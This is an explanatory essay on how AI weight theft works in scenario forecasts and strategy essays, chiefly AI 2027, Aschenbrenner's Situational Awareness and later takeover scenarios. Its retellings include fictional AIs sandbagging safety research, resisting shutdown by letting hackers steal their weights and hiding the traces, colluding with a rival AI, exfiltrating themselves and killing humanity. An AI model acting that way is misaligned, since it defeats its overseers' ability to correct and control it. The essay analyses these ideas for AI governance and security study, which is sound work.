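# The theft of AI model weights in scenario forecasts and wargames

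## What are model weights, and why do scenario writers have them stolen?

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers design the structure of the calculation, then use an automatic process called training to adjust its billions or trillions of weights until the predictions are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model, so companies guard the weights of their best models and sell customers only the output.

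Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of unreleased weights by an outsider, an insider or a state. It has become a common event in scenarios, strategy essays and wargames about the near future of AI. In the widely read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), China steals the leading American model in February 2027. How much such a theft would matter depends first on what the thief gets.

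### What the file holds, and what copying it saves

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the disk capacity of a well-equipped laptop. The research organisation RAND judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models (the most capable of their time) were already of that order of magnitude.

Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years of computing. Running a finished model, by RAND's estimate, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief who takes the weights gets the results of the computing, data collection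 and research without having to do any of it.

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it, but not the cost of running it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, describes a competitor serving a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". Copying the weights does cost almost nothing, but every answer still uses chips and electricity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which training stops growing at about GPT-4's level while the computing spent on running models grows a hundredfold. The theft then saves only the price of a GPT-4-class training run, which falls about fourfold a year, and a thief who wants to use the model as widely as the leading firms use theirs pays far more to run it than the theft saved. Training has not levelled off in this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,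 Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at roughly fivefold a year. Even so, the thief has to pay running costs, which rise with use.

RAND lists only two things that a thief needs besides the weights: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. The list omits the specialised serving software needed to run a model of this size across many chips at once, and the engineers who can adapt that software to the thief's hardware. *AI 2027* includes this difficulty. Its fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, has smuggled, outdated and domestic chips that are harder to use, and it struggles to get the stolen model running efficiently. The stolen copy also starts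 to become outdated immediately, because the American developer in the story updates its own weights every day.

### Four ways to gain from a rival's model

Suppose Firm A has trained a model that finds security flaws in software better than any other, and Firm B wants the same ability.

If B steals the weights, it has A's flaw-finding model as soon as it can load the file onto its chips. It can run the model without A's restrictions or monitoring and train it further for its own purposes. But it still lacks A's knowledge of how to build the next one.

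B might instead learn A's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train such a model. For example, an engineer who leaves A for B may remember how A generated its practice problems. B would still need to do its own training run, which might produce a model about as good as A's, but it could use the method again on every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before publication could have made every model it trained more usable. For this reason, they consider some secrets more valuable than any single model, but only to an organisation with the compute, data and engineers to exploit them.

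Secrets are also far easier to carry than weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) compares about two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of important secrets a month, little more than half a page of text. He calls the difference a factor of around a million, though his figures imply about two billion. He also assumes that around a thousand employees at a leading company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

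In distillation, B buys ordinary access to A's model without breaking in, sends it a few hundred thousand pieces of code, and trains its own model on the replies. B's model gains some of the ability of A's, more in the areas B asked about than elsewhere, but B must already have a decent model to train. RAND counts distillation among the ways of attacking weights because its definition of the risk includes mimicry as well as copying. Defending against distillation has little in common with defending against theft, because securing the server that holds the weights doesn't stop a customer from collecting the model's replies.

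Finally, A may publish the weights itself, and B downloads them. B then has the same weights a thief would have taken, but gains no advantage over anyone else who downloads them. The published model also may not be A's best. In *AI 2027*, an openly released model catches up with the leading company's Agent-0 when the company is already using the stronger Agent-1.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

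Most of the literature on weight theft uses the vocabulary of a 2024 RAND report, which sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they bring to a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, the protection a developer needs to stop those attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
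|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | About 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
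| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the strongest states | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The SL3 row includes insiders, although a disgruntled researcher doesn't have a team of ten or a million dollars. Such a person already has access, and RAND put insiders in that row because defending against them takes about as much effort as defending against a group with those resources.

The table also splits state attackers into two classes. The top cyber powers can run SL4-class operations more than a hundred times a year, but reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets. A scenario in which China attacks therefore has to assume how badly Beijing wants the model, because that determines how hard the attack will be and changes its budget by a factor of a hundred.

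RAND words its claims more cautiously for SL5, its highest security level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attempts. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. The SL5 benchmark includes storing weights on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security, compared with four layers at SL4 and two at SL3.

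The levels summarise expert judgement, which is least reliable for the highest levels, the ones most relevant to theft scenarios. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

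Dean defined the scale more precisely for *AI 2027*. A developer reaches a level when it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the attacker matched to that level to steal the weights in under two months. He also rated the protection of secrets on a separate scale, so a company can score fairly well on protecting its weights while its research methods leak freely.

### Forecasts, essays and exercises

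Writers use theft in three kinds of work, and each claims something different.

A scenario forecast is a narrative, with dates, that its writers offer as a plausible or likely course of events. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal for *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, but concede that it depicts one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland, one of the team, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI systems come to have goals of their own and how far the government gets involved. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals of the story's AI systems a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

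He also explained why a story made only of the most likely events would mislead. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the safest guess each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. A forecaster can therefore be right to include a theft even if the month, the model and the method turn out to be wrong. However, readers can't tell from the narrative alone which details the writers would defend and which they needed to get from one scene to the next.

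A strategy essay argues that a government or company should do something, and uses theft as a premise. It doesn't need a date or a plot, because the argument works if theft is likely and damaging enough to justify the remedy.

In a tabletop exercise, or wargame, people act for governments, companies or other parties in an invented crisis. The exercise shows how those players responded to the briefing they were given. If the organisers wrote the theft into the briefing, its occurrence is no evidence that a real theft is likely, although the players' reactions may still be informative. Exercises and scenarios also influence each other, so they may not be independent evidence when they agree. *AI 2027*, for example, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

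### What a theft does for the plot

Understanding why scenario writers have weights stolen in particular requires one more term, the AI R&D progress multiplier. It is how many times faster a developer makes algorithmic progress with its AI systems than it would without them. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI yields what a week and a half would yield without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) counts only better methods, not growth in computing power. Since the *AI 2027* team credits algorithms with about half of current AI progress, a multiplier of 1.5 would make overall progress only about a quarter faster. The values in the scenario are forecasts, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in a disclaimer added in December 2025 that the work relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

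In scenarios where AI speeds up AI research, a stolen model can speed up the thief's research. Agent-2, the model that China steals in *AI 2027*, triples the pace of its developer's algorithmic work. Every week, a rival without such help would fall behind by another two weeks of ordinary research. Stealing the weights would, in principle, stop the gap from growing. In practice, a thief with fewer chips should expect a smaller benefit, because the speedup accounts for the time that experiments take, and experiments need chips.

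Weight theft suits a scenario better than the theft of other secrets because it happens at a definite time. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence has been collecting secrets for years through a steady leak that is hard to detect, but it takes the weights in one morning. An alarm sounds, the company tells the White House, and officials who had been content to add clauses to a contract must now respond to an act by a foreign state. The theft also closes the gap between the countries in a single step, faster than any run of ordinary research successes would close it.

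The theft also gives both sides a reason to hurry. Lifland told AXRP that China was well behind before the theft, and that the race intensifies afterwards because it is closer. Later in the story, a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down after warning signs that the AI systems are working against their makers. Because of the theft, China is only a few months behind by then, so each month of delay would use up part of the lead.

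The writers did not necessarily include the theft for effect. The *AI 2027* team says that it was not aiming at any particular ending, and an event can be both convenient for a story and likely. But because the theft is convenient, it is worth checking how much the story depends on it. The American company in *AI 2027* is already racing China when the story opens, and Beijing begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, months before it takes the weights. If open weights and distillation would have kept China close anyway, the theft closes only a small gap. And a theft that nobody noticed, or that nobody could trace to China, might help DeepCent without involving the White House.

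## What happens in AI 2027 when China steals Agent-2?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote an earlier scenario that, by the team's account, anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs. He wrote *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the team's material into a readable story. Lifland told the podcast AXRP that they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced the team's follow-up in 2026, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance.

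The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also ran tabletop exercises and collected comments from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical research. They finished the "race" ending first, then returned to October 2027 and wrote a "slowdown" ending to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The theft happens eight months before the story splits, so it occurs in both versions.

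The 2027 in the title was the team's modal year for artificial general intelligence, meaning the single most likely one, as the team explained in a November 2025 note. Its members' medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders, which the story reaches in March 2027, was 2030. Some newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median and reported too large a change. The AI Futures Project set out to correct this error in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

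The team also considers its forecast through the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. After that, AI starts to speed up its own development noticeably, and the team thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The theft happens in February 2027, early in this less certain period. If models improve more slowly than in the story, the theft should come later too, because China is waiting for a model worth stealing.

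### China waits for a better model

In mid-2026 of the *AI 2027* scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, equivalent to about three million Nvidia H100 chips. DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote why the gap isn't smaller. DeepSeek released its R1 model only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but OpenAI had probably had something similar in-house for months. A six-month gap puts DeepCent level with OpenBrain's American competitors, which are three to nine months behind.

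In AI 2027, China's General Secretary commits to AI after years of distrusting software companies and preferring manufacturing. The government makes Chinese AI companies share their research and begins to merge their best people into a collective around DeepCent. It builds a huge, heavily guarded data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips there. Some Party members propose blockading or invading Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips. China still falls further behind on algorithms because its weaker models help its researchers less.

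Chinese intelligence therefore puts more effort into its plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. By now OpenBrain has reached SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The Chinese cyber force thinks it can get through with help from spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China could steal Agent-1 immediately, which would have raised its research speed by nearly half earlier in the year. It decides to wait for a stronger model, at the risk that better security will prevent the theft.

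Agent-2 is ready in January 2027. OpenBrain keeps it in-house, partly because tests suggest that it could survive and copy itself if it escaped. Only about 250 people know what it can do, 200 at the company and 50 in government. AI 2027 jokes about "legions" of Chinese spies inside OpenBrain, but according to a footnote, this inner circle includes several spies, many of whom act under coercion, for example because they have family in China.

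The American government learns about Agent-2 in a briefing in February. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he settles for new security requirements in the company's defence contract.

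Beijing orders the theft before those requirements can make a difference. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy the weights out in fragments in under two hours. The insider may be willing, coerced or unaware. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an abnormal transfer and alerts the company, but the weights still reach China. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. Its spies obtain American algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use because Russia has no serious AI project of its own.

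### Washington retaliates and tightens security

The White House sends military and intelligence staff to join OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. OpenBrain closes most of its data centres' outside connections. Throttling the fast links between the data centres that train its models would slow research too much, so OpenBrain leaves those open and monitors them more closely.

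The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has 40% of its AI computing power at Tianwan, where DeepCent can use the stolen model. The site is cut off from outside networks, which protects DeepCent from the attacks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, but the confrontation goes no further. The US does not tighten its restrictions on chip exports until six months later.

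In AI 2027, fear of another theft leads OpenBrain to remove some of the staff most likely to object to an unsafe model, and later to give such a model control of its network. From May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. One spy, who isn't Chinese, survives the purge and passes secrets to Beijing until August, when OpenBrain catches the spy by wiretapping its staff. By September, OpenBrain has put its newest model, Agent-4, in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because the risk of Chinese infiltration is so high. Agent-4 turns out to be working against the company.

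### Two months behind, at 10 against 25

DeepCent starts with about half of OpenBrain's computing power and has to run Agent-2 on an awkward mix of chips. AI 2027 argues that making such chips run efficiently is mostly a matter of effort and testing, which is work that suits Agent-2 itself, and that within a month or so DeepCent uses its hardware almost as well as the Americans use theirs. It is generous to assume that Agent-2 can solve much of this problem, since DeepCent has to get it running tolerably before it can help.

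OpenBrain soon surpasses Agent-2. In March it develops Agent-3, which codes better than any human and speeds up the company's algorithmic progress fourfold. The speedup reaches tenfold by June. Meanwhile, DeepCent trains Agent-2 further, and the remaining spy reports on Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4.

In August 2027, China is two months behind the Americans. Its AI systems give it a research multiplier of 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, while the American multiplier is now 25. DeepCent moves at only half OpenBrain's overall pace, mainly because it has too few chips. It has also lost its spy, so it will have to train its own models from now on.

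In AI 2027, China goes from six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 to two months behind in August 2027, partly because of the theft and partly because it pools its companies' research over the same period. But measured in research progress instead of calendar time, China is further behind than before the theft. In mid-2026, OpenBrain's research multiplier is around 1.5, so its six-month lead is worth at most about nine months of unaided progress. The two-month lead of August 2027 builds up while the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so it is worth somewhere between 20 and 50 months.

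That helps explain why neither government relaxes. American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), which gives only his own opinion, Alexander compares superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) to a nuclear monopoly. He argues that the country about to get it first has a strong incentive to use it straight away. A country that expects to come second, even by three months, may have to choose between giving in and doing something drastic, such as striking the leader's data centres. He writes that, at best, this prospect creates an opening for a deal.

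In August, Chinese leaders in the story consider two options. The doves suggest what is now the more moderate one, another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

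### How the lead enters the decision to slow down

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, some of the copies do better at safety research, which suggests Agent-4 had been holding back. Separate tests of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead "and with it, control over the future."

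In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee to decide whether to slow down AI development. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. They call both options extreme and unlikely.

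Their case for continuing depends on two beliefs. The first is that China would keep going if America stopped. The story gives the committee some reason to doubt this, since China has been asking for talks since August and joins international calls for a pause in the month of the vote. But a country that is losing a race has an obvious interest in stopping it, and American officials could reasonably suspect that Beijing would use the time to catch up. Nobody in the story tests China's offer. The second belief is that whoever loses the lead also loses control over the future, and the slowdown ending is directly relevant to that.

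No one arguing before the committee mentions the theft. It affects the debate only because it helped China get within two months of the United States, and an opponent of slowing down could have made much the same speech about any close rival. Alexander expects people to make this argument as soon as AI becomes good at hacking, because voters and officials won't want China's automated hackers to overtake America's. He doesn't make this prediction conditional on China having stolen anything.

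In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The evidence and the two-month lead are the same in both. Public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment tip the second vote, so the lead makes slowing down harder but doesn't rule it out.

### The race ending

OpenBrain hides the warning signs with superficial fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. By November the committee is ready to trust Agent-5 as well, because the members have seen nothing go wrong since their vote and China is still only a few months behind.

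By November, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, alarmed both by American power and by his own scientists' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In October, America had kept going because China was too close behind. If a narrow lead and a wide one both count as reasons to continue, neither a bigger lead nor preventing the theft would necessarily have made America more cautious.

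Each side's AI then persuades its own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give their AIs more control to keep up. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests. They combine their goals in a joint successor, which kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030.

### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who quintuple its expertise in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. They catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December 2027 the United States has lost its lead, as opponents of slowing down had predicted.

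In this branch, the United States regains its lead. In November the President had used emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%, and by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150. The American advantage in chips, which stealing weights could not remove, outlasts the advantage in models.

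DeepCent's leaders suspect that their own model is as misaligned as Agent-4 was. They can't investigate properly without falling further behind, so they choose a quick fix and hope that it works, but it fails. The fear of losing the race, which America had resisted for a few months, has now led to an unsafe model in China. The same fear returns in America in April 2028, when OpenBrain is about to rely on a superintelligent system whose safety tests were mostly written by other AI systems. Some of the staff beg for more time but are told that DeepCent is too close behind. This time the American system happens to be safe. It strikes a secret bargain with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, which betrays its own government, and a bloodless coup brings down the Communist Party around 2030.

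The slowdown ending is weak evidence that a country could give up its lead and recover. The team wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible, but wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so it was designed to end well. The team considers the vote to slow down better than the vote to race, but stresses that neither branch is a recommendation. It published its actual proposal in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the team now calls for an international deal in which America and China slow down together under verification, spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

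### The assumptions behind the theft

Each step from the theft to the committee's vote could have gone differently. The table lists the events in *AI 2027* alongside the assumptions behind them.

| Element | What happens | What the plot takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Chinese intelligence takes the model for DeepCent; Russia tries and fails | China has both the spies to get the weights and the chips to use them |
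| Target | The weights of Agent-2, which OpenBrain has not released | One copy is valuable even though OpenBrain updates the model daily |
| Moment | February 2027, about a month after Agent-2 is ready | China gains by waiting, and OpenBrain's security doesn't improve in time to stop it |
| Insider help | Someone's administrator credentials open the servers | Spies have already reached, or can pressure, people with the right access |
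| Detection | An AI monitor notices the transfer the same morning | OpenBrain notices too late to stop the theft, and the signs point clearly to a state |
| Response | Tighter security, failed cyberattacks, military moves around Taiwan | America retaliates without starting a war or crippling DeepCent |
| Effect on the lead | About six months in mid-2026, two months in August 2027 | DeepCent gets Agent-2 running well within a month or so, and stays close after OpenBrain moves on to better models |

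## How do other scenarios and strategy essays use theft?

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027* came out, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might arrive by about 2027, and that China could simply steal it. He uses this threat to argue that the American government must first help protect AI research and then take charge of it. The essays have no plot and don't set a date for the theft.

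Later writers turned the threat into stories, and some changed it a good deal. In one scenario Israel is the thief, and in two a model helps the thieves steal it.

### Secrets now, weights later

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner claims that the leading American companies are handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He sets separate deadlines for protecting algorithmic secrets and weights. He argues that secrets already needed full protection in 2024, because companies were working out the methods that AGI would depend on, such as ways to keep improving models after they run out of human text to learn from. Weights would become critical later, once a model could do AI research by itself. A thief who took GPT-4 in 2024 without knowing how OpenAI had made it would have gained little. But protecting weights against a state means redesigning hardware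 and data centres, which takes years, so he wanted companies to start at once.

He estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. A country that kept two to four years of such progress secret could therefore end up with the equivalent of a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He guesses that American export controls make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. If both figures are right, China could make up for the controls by stealing one year's worth of American methods.

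The calculation counts the full value of every stolen method as the thief's gain, as though Chinese researchers would never have found it themselves. Stealing a secret they would have discovered six months later gives them only a six-month head start. Some critics also argue that a stolen recipe is useless without the practical know-how of the people who developed it. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese companies have shown they can train large models, so they lack only the recipe, which someone could explain in an hour-long call. But companies that capable would probably also find some of the recipes on their own, so his reply makes the first problem worse.

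His evidence shows more clearly that stealing secrets would have been easy than that China was stealing them. Thousands of people, hardly vetted by their companies, had access to the most important secrets, and researchers talked at parties. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had tried to recruit nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China downloads the companies' research every night. The essay's one documented theft of AI secrets is the case of an engineer whom American prosecutors charged with taking Google's code. According to the indictment, he pasted the code into a notes application and saved the notes as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

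Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. Nobody can check this prediction from public information, because an unnoticed leak looks the same as an independent discovery by Chinese researchers. He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. If a Chinese company stays within months of them, it may have stolen their methods or worked them out itself, or Aschenbrenner may have overestimated how far ahead American companies would be without leaks.

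### Whether a theft decides the race

Aschenbrenner most fears a theft just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. If China then stole a model that could automate AI research, it could start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. America would lose its lead, and both countries would rush ahead without stopping to make their systems safe.

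In *AI 2027*, a similar theft does much less for China, because Agent-2 can't do AI research alone and DeepCent has less computing power than OpenBrain. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner considers it quite plausible that China will build larger AI data centres than America. He thinks China's chips are good enough, though a few generations old, and that electricity will be the scarce input for the largest data centres. In a decade, China added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. China would then need a theft only to catch up, because it could overtake America by building faster and taking fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team agree that China could steal a leading model but disagree about who would have more computing power afterwards. In their accounts, that largely determines whether the theft lets China win the race or only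 narrows the gap.

Aschenbrenner also worries about theft by states outside the AI race. He expects that North Korea or Iran could steal the weights too, and use them to hack or to develop biological weapons. *AI 2027* hardly discusses this danger. Yet a small state with few chips could benefit a good deal from a stolen model if it wanted a weapon, because it would only need to run the model well enough to solve a few problems. A country trying to keep up with OpenBrain would need to run it on a huge scale.

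Aschenbrenner thinks the main harm of losing the lead is that America would no longer have time to be careful. A developer with a lead of one or two years could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to work on safety, but one with a lead of one or two months couldn't. He doesn't expect a treaty to provide that time, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win.

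Aschenbrenner's plan depends on American leaders choosing to use their lead to work on safety. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, they have a three-month lead and refuse to do this. Aschenbrenner has a much longer lead in mind, but he doesn't explain why that would make the winning side more willing to pause.

### From locked laboratories to a government project

Aschenbrenner wants companies to start with ordinary precautions. He points out that trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. Once China makes AI its top intelligence target, he wants researchers to have security clearances and work in rooms built for handling classified information. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and nobody could run code without several people's approval. The computers that serve a finished model to users would need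 the same protection as those that train it, because they also hold the weights.

An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights from a private company that had made an all-out effort to protect them, if stealing them were its top priority. Only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect competing companies to adopt strict security voluntarily, because it slows them down while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. He argues that America would do better to progress at 90% of its pace and keep the gains as a national advantage than to keep no advantage because everything leaks immediately. This comparison makes the choice look too easy, because real security measures would stop only some thefts, and only some secrets would leak without them. The measures might still be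 worth a 10% slowdown, but that depends on how much leaking they prevent, which he doesn't estimate.

In *The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies will help trigger it. He also imagines officials weighing a proposed three-month delay after safety tests of a new system give ambiguous results, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The committee in *AI 2027* faces nearly the same choice.

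Aschenbrenner draws his historical argument for secrecy from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. The following year, a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published figures to check his result against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, a decision that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

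But the history of the bomb also gives reason to doubt that a government project would be secure. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, a laboratory guarded by the US Army. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a strategy report that cites Aschenbrenner, treats the AI companies as already penetrated by China and probably by other powers. It also warns that a national project built from today's components could have Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices inside its data centres. If that is right, a government that took over the companies would also inherit the spies inside them and their hardware, which would take years to replace.

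### Three American companies and two thefts

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project returned to the theft of Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* The scenario makes two large changes to *AI 2027*. It puts two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain, and it asks what Agent-4 would do if it resisted being shut down. The author wrote the scenario during a research training programme, with heavy involvement from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

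The first theft is much the same as before. China is more than six months behind and has spies in all three companies. It learns what Agent-2 can do and steals it in early 2027. DeepCent starts training its copy further, to release it as Deep-1. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to all three companies' security teams and new requirements to their contracts. This time the scenario mentions no retaliatory cyberattacks or military moves around Taiwan, possibly because it is only about 6,000 words long.

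The three companies are so close together that if OpenBrain were too well protected, Chinese hackers could steal from NeuroMorph or Elaris instead and lose only about a month. America's lead over China would then be little safer than the worst protected of the three companies. But the hackers target OpenBrain, as in *AI 2027*, which suggests that the author carried the theft over without rethinking it for a closer race.

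In September, Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain may be about to shut it down. It could copy its weights to outside computers, but there it would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no alibi if someone caught it. Chinese attempts at theft are common, and OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for much of its cybersecurity, so Agent-4 lets the next attempt succeed and covers the tracks, without even the hackers knowing they had help. At DeepCent, Agent-4 secretly joins forces with Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and makes Deep-1 far more capable. By early November, America has fallen behind China for the first time.

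Nobody has noticed this theft, but American intelligence sees that DeepCent's model has improved enormously in less than two months. The President responds by using emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. A government that sees its rival's progress may react in much the same way whether or not it knows about a theft. However, American officials don't find out that Agent-4, which they have just ordered OpenBrain to shut down, has also been working in China.

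Agent-4 then has its weights posted on public websites. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, start using it, and America responds by imposing sanctions and offering to share 15% of its AI computing power with governments that accept inspections. America narrowly regains the lead in December because it has more computing power. The crisis ends in a treaty that the AI systems have secretly shaped to suit themselves. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence was a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar upheavals happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises.

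### Israel as the thief

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, published in February 2025 by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a theft by Israel, an American partner. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and not a prediction. In it, the leading company, OpenEye, releases a model called U2.5 in late 2025. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sees the model's value for military operations and steals it along with earlier models.

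This first theft, by the Mossad, has almost no effect on the plot. OpenEye doesn't respond, and no rival company catches up because of it. OpenEye's staff feel they have no time to stop and think, but they would feel that way without the theft, because two American companies are only four months behind and a Chinese one is seven months behind.

The Mossad can't get the next model, U3, because U3 handles OpenEye's security. It reads every log and code change and inspects security camera footage. But U3 is secretly working against the company. In early 2026, it stops guarding the weights and gives a compressed copy of itself to a Mossad informant on the staff. Within months it is running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia, and it gets onto the internet through a cloud server that Russian hackers hastily set up. U3 later tricks America and China into a war and releases biological weapons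 that kill most of humanity.

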